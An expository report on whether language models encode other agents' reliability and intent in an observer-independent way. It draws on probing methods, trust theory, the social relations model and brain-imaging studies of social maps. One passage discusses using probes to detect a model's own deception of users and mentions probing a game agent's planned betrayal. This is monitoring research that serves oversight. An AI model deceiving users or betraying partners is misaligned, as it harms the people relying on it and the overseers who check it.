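# Searching neural networks for agent-neutral representations of other agents' reliability and intent

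## The question and the background it needs

A neural network represents an agent's reliability if it internally encodes how far others can count on what the agent says or does. The representation is agent-neutral if it stays the same no matter who observes the agent, who is speaking or who bears the consequences. The agent may be a person, a company or another program. Researchers do not yet know whether trained networks contain such representations. The same question arises for intent, meaning what an agent is trying to bring about, and in particular whether it means to help, harm or deceive.

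A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of text. When it processes a story in which Alice misled Bob, it computes different internal numbers than it would have if Alice had told Bob the truth. The difference might encode any of four things. The first is "Alice is unreliable". The second is "Alice is unreliable to Bob", which is a fact about a pair of people. The third is "the person now described is unreliable", a label that applies to Alice only while the text is about her. The fourth is "Alice is a risk to me", where "me" is the model or the character whose lines it is writing.

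All four encodings would probably lead the model to the same answer about whether Bob should lend Alice money, but some stop applying when the story changes. If Alice starts dealing with Carol, the second encoding doesn't cover those dealings. If the story moves on to Dan, the third no longer concerns Alice. If Alice is a character in a novel who could never harm the model, the fourth doesn't apply. Only the first, "Alice is unreliable", is agent-neutral and would hold through every change.

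The term "agent-neutral" comes from moral philosophy. A reason for acting is agent-neutral if one can state it without mentioning the person who has it ("it would relieve someone's pain") and agent-relative if one cannot ("it would relieve my pain"). Thomas Nagel drew this distinction under other names in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative", and Nagel adopted them in *The View from Nowhere* (1986).

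### Egocentric and allocentric

Research on how people and animals find their way draws a related distinction between egocentric and allocentric frames of reference. *The Role of Temporal Order in Egocentric and Allocentric Spatial Representations* introduces it with the example of a cup that is one metre from me and also one metre from a book. "One metre from me" is egocentric because it places the cup relative to the observer, so it goes out of date as soon as the observer moves. "One metre from the book" is allocentric. It places the cup relative to something else and stays true if I walk round the table.

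*Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (Hauser, 2026) illustrates the difference with two animals. The desert ant keeps track of the distance and direction to its nest, updating both with every step. If an experimenter moves an ant that is heading home, it walks to where the nest would have been. Fruit bats can find their way home after being moved. In one experiment, researchers released bats about 80 km from their cave, some of them inside a crater that hid every familiar landmark. Those bats flew at random until they cleared the cliffs, then headed home. They seem to have had a map of where places are relative to one another, and to have needed only to locate themselves on it.

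Hauser also argues that the distinction applies to properties that have nothing to do with space. In Hauser's argument, the ant's record contains a distance and a bearing but nothing that represents the ant, which is the implicit starting point. An encoding of "risk" attached to Alice could likewise leave out the observer because the observer is always the same. It would look just like an agent-neutral encoding until somebody changed the observer.

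In *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, Thompson and Parkinson (2024) apply the terms "egocentric" and "allocentric" to knowledge about people. On their account, knowing how close I am to someone, in order to decide how far to trust them, is egocentric, while working out who would be the most trustworthy person to confide in about a delicate matter is allocentric. "Allocentric" doesn't fully match "agent-neutral", because "Alice is unreliable to Bob" leaves out the observer but still depends on Bob. How we judge a trait also depends on the standard of comparison. In an example from *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others*, a person who enjoys intellectual discussion may seem more enthusiastic than you but less enthusiastic than a university professor, even though the person's preference is the same in both comparisons.

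The spatial terms are not fully settled. *Navigating space and the developing mind* notes that authors sometimes misapply the term "allocentric" to representations that still rely on angles measured from the observer. Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, goes further and suggests that all spatial representations may depend on egocentric ones. If something similar holds in language models, a network might compute an observer-free estimate of Alice from observer-relative components. The estimate would still count as observer-free as long as it did not change with the observer.

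### How a transformer works, and how to look inside one

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-J-6B, a small open model, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J-6B). In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately (Karayalçin, 2026, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*). For example, attention could move information about Alice from an earlier sentence to the word "she".

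Neither step overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) can write a whole layer as two sums:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every later layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is the natural place to look for information the model has computed and may use again. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, including those in the residual stream.

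A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. For example, texts about happy people might lie further along it than texts about sad ones. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that language models represent features as directions. Researchers usually find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the property from activations.

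To see how a probe works, suppose a model's residual stream held only two numbers, and four sentences about Alice produced the activations below. One probe that separates them adds the two numbers and subtracts 2 to get a score. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability.

| Sentence | Activations | Score | Probability of "reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice repaid the loan | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
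| Alice kept the secret | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Alice misled Bob | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Alice forged the receipt | (1, −1) | −2 | 0.12 |

The probe's direction is (1, 1), since moving that way raises the score fastest. Suppose the story then moves on to Dan, and the model now records Alice as (2, 0) if she is reliable and (0, 2) if she is not. The probe gives both points a score of 0, which means a 50% chance that Alice is reliable. The information is still present but lies along a different direction, and a new probe that subtracts the second number from the first would separate the two cases perfectly. Cross-frame transfer means training a probe in one frame and testing it, unchanged, in another, and it fails in this toy model. If the model had used the same direction for Alice in both frames, the first probe would still have worked.

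A probe can show that information is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. One way to test whether the model uses it is steering, in which the researcher adds a direction to the activations during a run and watches the output. Adding (1.5, 1.5) to the point for "Alice misled Bob" moves it to (1.5, 2.5) and raises its score from −1 to 2. If the model then recommends lending Alice money, the direction had some influence on the recommendation. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in a controlled way, copies activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output shifts toward that of the run they came from. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) expresses the result as the change produced by the patch divided by the full difference between the two runs. Zero means that patching the layer did not change the output,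 and one means that it produced the full difference.

A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates a probe and an intervention, and shows why a network that only predicts text would come to represent agents. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, so inferring the author's type from the opening helps to predict the rest. Andreas trained a small network, of an older kind than the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy, and setting the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles made it produce A-type propositions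 89% of the time. In a sense the probe detected reliability, since the third type of author contradicts itself. But it was only tested on the author of the text being processed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would represent an author described by someone else in the same way.

### Why people want to know

Language models deal with people and programs, but asking a model for its impression of them works badly. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) had three small models write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and then asked the same models for their impression of the sender. When the question was "What is your impression of me?", the answers matched the original traits about half the time, no better than chance, because the models leaned heavily towards calling the user warm and competent. When the question was about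 the unnamed author of a text, the match rose to between 60% and 81%. Linear probes on the models' activations did better still, at 80 to 90% for warmth and 75 to 85% for competence. In the psychological theory that the study uses, warmth is perceived intent and competence is the ability to act on it, so these probes are close to the representations this report is about. The probes also predicted the quality of the model's reply and how much it hedged, so the impressions appear to matter to the user.

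The question has more practical importance for teams of AI agents. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a method for giving each agent a record of the others' stable habits, such as repeated failures or a tendency to drift from the goal. If models already hold such a record in their activations, a developer would want to know whether it describes the other agent in general or only how that agent deals with one partner. Behaviour alone also does not show why an agent made a bad decision. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an earlier benchmark distinguished misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use the estimate.

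If a model encodes "Alice is deceiving Bob" and "I am deceiving the user" in the same way, a probe trained on fictional characters might also detect the model's own deception. If it encodes them separately, the probe would miss the case that worries people most. There is some reason to expect separate encodings. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 open-weight models and found that 13 of them internally represent their own messages differently from other text. Whether that difference affects how a model encodes honesty is a further question. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) probes for a game-playing agent's own planned betrayal, which is different from the agent's estimate of its opponent.

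### What researchers have tested so far

The question as a whole is a hypothesis that combines three literatures that rarely cite one another. Neuroscientists study cognitive maps and social space. Other researchers probe transformers for models of the world, such as the state of a board game. A third group, mostly in the past two years, has looked in language models for representations of trust, emotions, beliefs and intentions.

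The complete test would train a reliability probe in one frame and apply it unchanged while varying the observer, the speaker, the injured party and the agent's role. It would then intervene on the activations to see whether the model's judgements changed accordingly. About a dozen searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026, nearly all on language models, found no study that did all of this. The searches did not cover blogs, forums or the rest of the web, where interpretability researchers also publish, so an informal attempt may well exist.

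The searches found studies that fall short in different ways. Liao and Cao come closest on reliability, combining probes, patching and steering. They showed screenshots of the same news articles under different mastheads to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In their main model, the log-odds of answering "Yes" to whether the source was credible ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, and the ordering of the eight outlets largely agreed with professional ratings (a rank correlation of 0.88). Steering along the direction they found reduced the extent to which the masthead overrode the article's content by 41%. This is good evidence that a model can hold a graded estimate of a source's credibility and act on it. But the experiments vary only the source and keep the observer the same.

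Two studies of trust between people also stay within one frame. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) built one direction in GPT-J-6B for "Katherine trusts Alice" and another for "Alice trusts Katherine", so each direction represents, by design, a relation between an observer and a target. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) probed three models for how trustworthy human readers had found the people who wrote 1,400 personal accounts of their purchases. The best single component in each model reached a modest 62% to 67% accuracy, and picking the best of many components inflates that figure. According to both papers, nobody had looked for their subject inside a model before.

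The studies that do vary the speaker or the position concern other properties. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for those of the other party. The model uses both sets for humans, the assistant and invented characters. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with one of fifteen traits. The model kept the trait of the character being described in one "slot" and that of the previous character in another, and the two slots had almost nothing in common (their probe weights correlated at 0.11). Neither study varied who was doing the judging, and honesty was only one of the fifteen traits in the second. Still, both results look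 more like "the person now described is unreliable" than like "Alice is unreliable", so evidence for an agent-neutral representation would have to rule out this role-bound reading.

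## Deciding what would count as agent-neutral

Before searching a network for an agent-neutral representation, researchers have to decide which property to look for and how constant it must be. Trustworthiness, an obvious candidate, covers several qualities, some of which depend on who does the trusting. Below, the observer is the agent who judges, and the target is the agent being judged.

### The parts of trustworthiness

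In a model of trust within organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) split trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having the skills for a specific domain, so a good analyst may still be the wrong person to phone an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to help the observer for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the observer finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues note a similar division in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's standing depends on intelligence, character and goodwill towards the listener.

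A person can have some of these qualities without the others. A mentor may be skilled and honest but feel no attachment to a junior colleague, so the colleague might be unwise to confess a mistake to them. Another may mean well but damage the colleague's career by not knowing who in the company should hear what.

The qualities also depend on the observer to different degrees. Ability varies with the task, but its definition doesn't mention the observer. Benevolence is defined as goodwill towards the observer. Integrity falls in between, because whether Alice keeps to her principles is a fact about Alice, but whether those principles are acceptable depends on who is judging. Someone who pursues profit at any cost has integrity only in the eyes of an observer who accepts that principle. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because people can hear about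 it from others, while evidence of benevolence towards themselves takes time to collect.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, start from what the observer has to believe. The observer must think the target competent, willing to do the task, and persistent enough not to change their mind. Willingness and persistence are what make the target predictable. The observer must also think that circumstances will allow success. If each belief has a strength between 0 and 1, and the strengths are independent, the degree of trust is a product:

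trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

willingness = intention × persistence

Suppose Dan is eager but clumsy, with an opportunity of 0.9, an ability of 0.4, an intention of 0.9 and a persistence of 1. Erin is capable but half-hearted, with 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying the four values gives each of them a score of 0.324. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a single number leaves out what people need to know, since training might help Dan but would do little for Erin. A probe trained to separate "trusted" from "distrusted" characters could have the same defect and detect only the product. It could also pick up opportunity, which is a property of the circumstances, not the target. Someone can trust a friend completely and still expect the friend to fail at an impossible task.

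The parts map onto reliability and intent roughly as follows.

| Part | Mainly concerns | What it depends on besides the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ability or competence | Reliability | The domain or task |
| Persistence | Reliability | The task and any competing goals |
| Integrity (keeping to one's principles) | Reliability | Little else |
| Integrity (having acceptable principles) | Intent | The observer's standards |
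| Willingness | Intent | The task and who wants it done |
| Benevolence | Intent | The person affected |

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* shows why a search should treat reliability and intent separately. An employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. They can rely on him for good treatment, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. He would score high on reliability and low on intent, and a single "trustworthiness" score would hide that difference.

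Intent is harder to make agent-neutral than reliability. *Transitivity in Trust* (Falcone and Castelfranchi) considers when one person can safely take over another's trust in a third. It treats competence as fairly stable from one observer to the next and willingness as "more relation-based". If Bob can rely on Alice because she is his friend, Carol cannot assume that Alice will help her too. But if Alice works for money, Carol can become a customer, and if Alice helps anyone in need, Carol only has to be in need. Good intent can therefore be agent-neutral if it is goodwill towards whoever is involved. Bob's reliance on Alice may also make her try harder, while Carol's might not. If this account is right, a network is more likely to have an agent-neutral code for competence than for goodwill, though nobody seems to have compared them.

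### Separating the target from the observer

Psychologists have a way to measure how much of a judgement comes from the target. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s under the name of the social relations model. Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, illustrates it with a fan's opinion of Beyoncé's talent. Part of that opinion reflects how talented the fan thinks singers are in general. Another part reflects how fans in general rate Beyoncé. Whatever remains belongs to this fan's view of this singer. As an equation, observer i's rating of target j is:

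rating(i, j) = mean + observer effect(i) + target effect(j) + relationship effect(i, j) + error

The target effect is the agent-neutral part because it is the same whoever gives the rating. Mayer and colleagues' model includes something close to an observer effect, the propensity to trust, which is a stable trait that determines how much observers trust people they know nothing about.

Suppose that A, B and C rate the honesty of X, Y and Z out of ten.

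| | X | Y | Z | Mean | Observer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | |
| Target effect | +2 | 0 | −2 | | |

The overall mean is 5. B rates generously and C harshly, while X has a good reputation and Z a bad one. These effects alone predict that A will give X a rating of 5 + 0 + 2 = 7. A actually gives 8, so the relationship between them accounts for the remaining +1. The same subtraction leaves −1 for A's rating of Y, −1 for B's rating of X, +1 for B's rating of Y, and 0 for the other five ratings.

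Summing the squared effects shows how much each source contributes to the variation. Every target effect appears in three ratings, so the targets contribute 3 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 24. The observers contribute 3 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 6, and the four leftovers contribute 4. The total is 34, so the target accounts for 71%, the observer for 18% and the relationship for 12%. With so few raters, the averages also absorb some of the leftover variation by chance. The standard correction for this gives estimated variance shares of about 69%, 13% and 19%, and studies usually report these estimates.

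One rating per cell cannot separate the relationship share from error. The encyclopedia entry *Social Relations Model* puts the "unique dyadic relationship or error" into a single term. If A rated X again next week and gave another 8, the extra point would look like a real feature of how A sees X. If A gave 6, the two ratings would average 7 and the extra point would disappear. For a network, several paraphrases of one story could provide the repeated ratings.

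To apply the model to a network, a researcher would fill the cell for A and X with a probe's score for X on a text that presents X from A's point of view. A large target share would mean that the scores depend largely on the target. The facts about X must be the same in each text, because a network that lowers its estimate of X after A sees X steal something is responding to evidence about X.

The design also needs several observers for each target and several targets for each observer. Kenny (2021) points out that the model cannot be used when each person belongs to only one pair, as with married couples. The same limitation applies to the trust directions that Debnath and colleagues built in GPT-J-6B, because the stories they used involve only one pair, Katherine and Alice.

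Human judgements depend less on the target than the invented ratings above suggest. Even for physical attractiveness, Kenny puts the target's share of the variance at about 35%. Language models learn from what people write, so they learn from judgements that depend a good deal on who made them. Relationships matter too. In a study of liking, Kenny and William Nasby found that people who like others in general are not, on average, better liked, but if Jack particularly likes Jill, she tends to particularly like him. Recording such facts would help a network predict stories, so finding a code for "Alice is unreliable to Bob" would not be evidence that the network lacks an agent-neutral code.

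Kenny also defines a target effect relative to a stated class of observers and a stated class of targets, such as music fans and singers, or the members of one sorority. Anyone claiming neutrality therefore has to say which observers the claim covers. A model's representation of Alice's honesty might be the same whichever character in a novel is observing her, but change when the observer is the model itself.

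### The objection that trust is a three-place relation

Many philosophers would question whether there is anything neutral to find. Russell Hardin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that "trust is generally a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X". You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the great majority of writers on trust treat this three-place form as basic and derive plain "A trusts B" from it. Katherine Hawley, for example, defines the plain form as relying on someone to meet whatever commitments they have. Falcone and Castelfranchi add two more places, for the context and the observer's goal. If this is right, "How trustworthy is Alice?" is an incomplete question, like "How far is Paris?", and a network could not store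 an answer to it.

Trustworthiness may not be agent-neutral, even if it is a property and not, like trust, an attitude that someone holds. Some accounts define the property partly in relation to the person who trusts. In a passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, Hardin explains that I trust you because you value our relationship and therefore take my interests into account. You may have no such reason to consider a stranger's interests. *Whom Do We Trust?* analyses trustworthiness as competence, predictability and responsiveness to the person who trusts, and holds that none of these is a fixed characteristic of the target.

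The philosophers who reject the three-place view don't provide what the search needs either, because their accounts still include the observer. Faulkner, in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, holds that "X trusts Y" and "X is trusting" are the fundamental forms. One of his reasons, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind. Domenicucci and Holton add that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for some particular thing about her. Both arguments remove the task from the relation but leave the observer in it, and "X is trusting" describes only the observer.

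A better reply is to accept that trust has three places and measure how much each one matters. *Trust within Limits* argues that the basic notion is "X trusts Y in domain D". If the domain is fixed, say as keeping accounts, only the observer and the target can vary. A relation can include an observer and still hardly change when the observer does. The social relations model measures how much it changes, and in the worked table above, 71% of the variation followed the target.

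Suppose instead that A had rated X, Y and Z at 7, 5 and 3, B had rated them at 3, 7 and 5, and C had rated them at 5, 3 and 7. Every observer's mean and every target's mean would then be 5, and all the variation would come from particular observer-target pairs. The objection would be correct for those ratings, because nobody would be more honest than anyone else except according to a particular observer. But it would rule out a neutral property altogether only if it were correct in every domain.

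At least one philosophical account describes an agent-neutral disposition. The Stanford entry cites Nancy Nyquist Potter's distinction between "specific trustworthiness", which holds within certain relationships, and "full trustworthiness", a disposition to be trustworthy towards everyone. Differences between people in full trustworthiness would appear in the target effects, while differences in specific trustworthiness alone would appear mostly in the relationship effects.

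The reply supports only the claim that Alice is reliable about accounts, which is narrower than the claim that Alice is reliable. To establish the broader claim, a researcher would also have to vary the domain and check whether Alice's target effect stayed the same. For competence, the effect would probably change, because skills are so specific. Honesty might carry over better from accounts to personal promises, but that is a guess.

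### Neutral does not mean true

A target effect shows that observers agree, but they can agree on something false. Kenny lists consensus (whether Khloé and Kourtney both see Kim as friendly) and accuracy (whether Kim is friendly) as separate questions.

A shared prejudice can even make a judgement look more neutral than it otherwise would. Suppose Z has a foreign accent and all three observers in the worked table took four points off for it. Without the prejudice, they would have given Z scores of 7, 8 and 6, which average 7, the same as X's. The observer effects and the leftovers would not change, because every observer applied the same penalty. But the target sum of squares would be 8 instead of 24, and the target's share would be 44% instead of 71%.

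The same could happen in a language model. If most of the people who wrote its training text distrusted some group, the model might encode the group's members as unreliable from every point of view. A probe for this encoding would transfer perfectly between observers, so cross-frame transfer cannot detect the error. A researcher has to compare the encoding with what the target actually did, which is possible in a story whose author has decided the facts. Agreement with outside opinion is weaker evidence. Liao and Cao's main model ranked news outlets much as professional raters do, which is reassuring to the extent that the raters are right.

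A judgement can also be true without being neutral. If Alice cheats only Bob, "Alice is unreliable to Bob" is accurate, but averaging over everyone she deals with makes her seem fairly honest. The relationship effect would be more useful to Bob than that average.

### How constant the code has to be

So far, "the same" has meant the same score. Inside a network, it can mean at least three things: a shared direction, a shared geometry or a shared judgement. These differ in strength, and each needs its own test.

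A toy network might represent each target with two numbers, placing X at (2, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−2, 0) when A is the observer. A probe trained on these points would read the first number. If the network places the three targets along the same line when B is the observer, the two frames share a direction and the probe transfers.

The positions need not be identical. B is a generous rater, so the network might shift everyone up by one, to (3, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The order and spacing stay the same, but a probe that classifies anything above 0.5 as reliable would now classify Y as reliable. Its accuracy would drop even though the direction had not changed. A transfer test should therefore check the probe's ranking of the targets as well as its classification accuracy.

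Now suppose that when B is the observer, the network uses its second number instead, placing X at (0, 2), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (0, −2). The old probe fails, as it did when the story about Alice moved on to Dan. But X and Y are still 2 apart, as are Y and Z, and X and Z are still 4 apart. The two frames have the same geometry, but along different directions. Researchers can detect this with representational similarity analysis, which compares the pattern of similarities among the items in each code, regardless of the directions the codes use.

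Three targets are far too few for such a comparison, because their distances could easily match by accident. Even a match among many targets could come from something other than reliability that makes some characters resemble one another, such as their sex or their jobs. The distances also do not determine which end of the line means "reliable", since they would be the same if X and Z changed places. Someone therefore has to label a few targets in the new frame before the code is of any use.

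In the loosest case, the frames share neither a direction nor a geometry. With a third number available, the network might place X, Y and Z at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) when B is the observer. These points are equally far apart, so Y is not between X and Z. Later layers could still learn to turn this different code into the same advice the network gives when A is the observer, which is lending to X, caution with Y and refusing Z.

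Different codes that lead to the same answer must converge somewhere in the network, even if only at the output. If they converge in a middle layer, that layer may contain a shared direction that earlier layers lack, so a claim about neutrality should specify the layer as well as the observers. If they converge only when the network outputs the word "refuse", its behaviour is agent-neutral, but it may have no agent-neutral representation that produces this behaviour.

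Only a shared direction fully meets the definition of an agent-neutral representation, because it is the only case in which the encoding itself stays the same across frames. With a shared direction, a developer could train a probe on fictional characters and apply it directly to the other agents in a team. With a shared geometry, the developer would also need some labelled examples from the new frame to align the two codes. With only a shared judgement, each frame would need its own probe, and the developer could not monitor a frame for which there were no examples. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly perpendicular codes for the speaker's emotions and the other party's emotions, which rules out a shared direction between those two roles but is compatible with a shared geometry.

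## What brain studies suggest the code might look like

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that animals find their way with a cognitive map, an internal model of their surroundings that lets them work out routes they have never taken. *A specific brain network for a social map in the human brain* recounts that John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later suggested the hippocampus holds this map. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at many spots that form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Neuroscientists have since asked whether these regions also map things other than places, such as the people someone knows. If they do, the map's frame of reference may suggest what to look for in an artificial neural network.

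### How a scanner can detect a map

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag nerve cell activity by a few seconds. A scan divides the brain into blocks called voxels, often about 3 mm across. Voxels are far too large to pick out a single place cell or grid cell, so researchers look for traces that a map would leave in the overall signal.

In the simplest test, a researcher calculates one number for each moment of the experiment, such as the distance between two people in an abstract space, then checks where in the brain the signal rises and falls with that number. Representational similarity analysis instead compares patterns across many voxels, which should be more alike for two people who are closer together in that space.

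To look for grid cells, researchers rely on the symmetry of the lattice. A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, and the signal should be slightly stronger when someone moves along one of its axes than when they move between two of them. The prediction is a wave with six peaks in a full circle:

signal ∝ cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of movement and φ is the orientation of that person's lattice. If φ is 10°, the signal should peak at 10°, reach its lowest point at 40° and peak again at 70°. Researchers estimate φ from one part of the data and test the prediction on another, because a wave fitted to noise will always match that noise to some extent. In an abstract space, θ is the angle of the line from the first person the participant thinks about to the second.

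### A space with the participant at its origin

Tavares, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2015), in *A Map for Social Navigation in the Human Brain*, had 18 people play a 26-minute role-playing game in a brain scanner. The player had just moved to a new town and had to find a job and a home by getting to know the locals, who were cartoon characters. During these conversations, the player chose between two replies. Some choices concerned power, such as whether to comply with a character's demand, and others concerned affiliation, such as whether to have a personal conversation. Each of the five main characters came up in six choices of each type, while a sixth character only made small talk.

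Every choice moved the character one step along the power axis or the affiliation axis. Each character started at (0, 0), where the first coordinate is affiliation and the second is power. The player stayed at (6, 0), the point of greatest closeness and equal power. At each choice, the researchers calculated the length of the vector from the player to the character and the cosine of its angle.

Suppose a character has reached (2, 3). If we ignore a correction for the number of earlier interactions, the vector is (−4, 3), its length is 5 and the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. A character with the same power but more affiliation, at (5, 3), has the vector (−1, 3), a length of 3.2 and a cosine of 0.95. The same amount of power therefore changes the angle more when the character is closer to the player.

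The signal in the left hippocampus followed the angle and was higher for characters with more power relative to the player. Three other regions also followed the angle. Only the posterior cingulate cortex and adjoining precuneus, near the back of the brain's inner surface, followed the length, or overall social distance. When Tavares and colleagues analyzed each player's brain data using another player's coordinates, they found no effects anywhere, so the result depended on the player's own choices and not just on the storyline.

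Players whose hippocampus tracked the angle more strongly also described themselves as less socially avoidant (a correlation of −0.52) and less neurotic (−0.69). These correlations come from only 18 people, so they are imprecise. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.79 to −0.07 for the first, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

The space is egocentric because the player is its origin. Tavares and colleagues take affiliation to cover warmth and trustworthiness, and power to cover competence, so the axes are close to intent and ability. But the coordinates describe a character's relationship to one particular player, so "Alice is a risk to me" would fit into this space more easily than "Alice is unreliable".

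Tavares and colleagues also tested a model they called non-egocentric, measuring each vector from the character's starting point. The regions that tracked this vector's angle also responded to making choices in general, so the researchers concluded that the hippocampus tracks relationships egocentrically. They acknowledged that they had not compared an egocentric task with an allocentric one.

The non-egocentric model was a weak alternative because it moved the origin but its axes still measured each character's relationship to the player. A character three steps up, for example, is still someone the player has given way to. A proper alternative would have needed facts about how the characters treat one another, or people in general, and this model had none. The experiment is therefore evidence that the hippocampus can carry an egocentric social code, but it provides little evidence about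 whether the brain also has an agent-neutral one.

Schafer's *Neural Trajectories of Conceptually Related Events* used the same game to study whether the hippocampus follows each relationship as a trajectory, a sequence of patterns that reflects how the relationship changes. The study combined the original 18 players with 32 new ones. Its first version, which eLife published with the reviews, reported decoding a character's changing position from hippocampal activity.

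One reviewer doubted that this amounted to an abstract social space. The reviewer argued that if the hippocampus had such a space, another brain region should be able to decode a character's power from it without knowing which character it was. The study had shown only that choices about power and choices about affiliation produced different patterns, which might reflect the type of question. Unless the code held across relationships, the reviewer wanted a narrower claim about trajectories specific to each relationship. In that case, the brain would use different codes for dealings with Olivia and Peter, and learning to decode one would not help with the other.

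The same reviewer raised a problem with timing. Brain signals recorded close together tend to resemble each other, and a character's position also changes only one step at a time. Two quantities that both change slowly can correlate even if they are unrelated. Schafer and colleagues replied that choices about the same character were on average more than a minute apart. They had also found that decoding worked better with the real trajectories than with shuffled ones that had the same start and end. On the main objection, they promised to test whether the code was consistent across characters.

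The revised version compares all pairs of choices, including pairs that involve different characters, and controls for the time between them. Patterns in the right hippocampus were more alike when the positions were closer together. This supports a shared map, but the analysis pooled all 1,770 pairs from the sixty choices, and the 330 pairs that involve a single character could account for part of the effect. Training a decoder on some characters and testing it on the others would be more convincing. But the player would still be the observer in every relationship, so this test could show that the code is the same for different targets without showing whether it is the same for different observers.

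### A hierarchy that leaves the participant out

Seongmin Park and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, built social spaces in which the participant has no position. In their first experiment, reported in *Map Making* (Park, Miller and colleagues, 2020), 27 participants learned about two groups of eight invented entrepreneurs who differed in competence and popularity. They learned one dimension per day by comparing two entrepreneurs who were one rank apart, and they never saw the full ranking. In the scanner, they judged which of two entrepreneurs from different groups ranked higher on one dimension, and were right about 94% of the time.

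Each question concerned only one dimension, but activity patterns in the hippocampus, the entorhinal cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex reflected both. Suppose two entrepreneurs differ by one rank in competence and three in popularity. Only the difference of 1 matters for a question about competence, but their distance on the map is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. The brain activity fit the distance on the map better. A neural network might combine traits in the same way, in which case a probe trained to read competence could respond partly to popularity, even on texts that ask only about competence.

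Park, Miller and Boorman (2021), in *Inferences on a Multidimensional Social Hierarchy Use a Grid-like Code*, used a single group of 16 entrepreneurs, one for each combination of four ranks in popularity (the ability to attract crowdfunding) and four in competence (technical skill). After similar training, 21 participants chose the better business partner for a given entrepreneur. A partnership's value was the higher of the two popularity ranks multiplied by the higher of the two competence ranks. For example, an entrepreneur with a popularity of 2 and a competence of 4 would get 3 × 4 = 12 from a partner with a popularity of 3 and a competence of 1, but only 2 × 4 = 8 from a partner with a popularity of 2 and a competence of 3. The participants chose correctly nearly 99% of the time.

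As in the first experiment, entrepreneurs who were closer together in the hierarchy produced more similar patterns in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Distance in two dimensions explained the patterns better than distance in either one, although the correlations for the single dimensions were tiny, between 0.04 and 0.07. The signal in the entorhinal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the brain behind the forehead, also had the six peaks that a grid would produce. Park and colleagues found no such effect for four, five, seven or eight peaks. When they scanned the same people about nine days later, the grid's orientation was consistent with the first session.

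Of the experiments on social maps, this one comes closest to showing an agent-neutral code for competence. An entrepreneur's rank doesn't depend on the participant, and each line through the space starts from the entrepreneur who needs a partner rather than the participant. The participants could have solved the task with two separate rankings, but their brain activity suggests that they combined them into a two-dimensional map.

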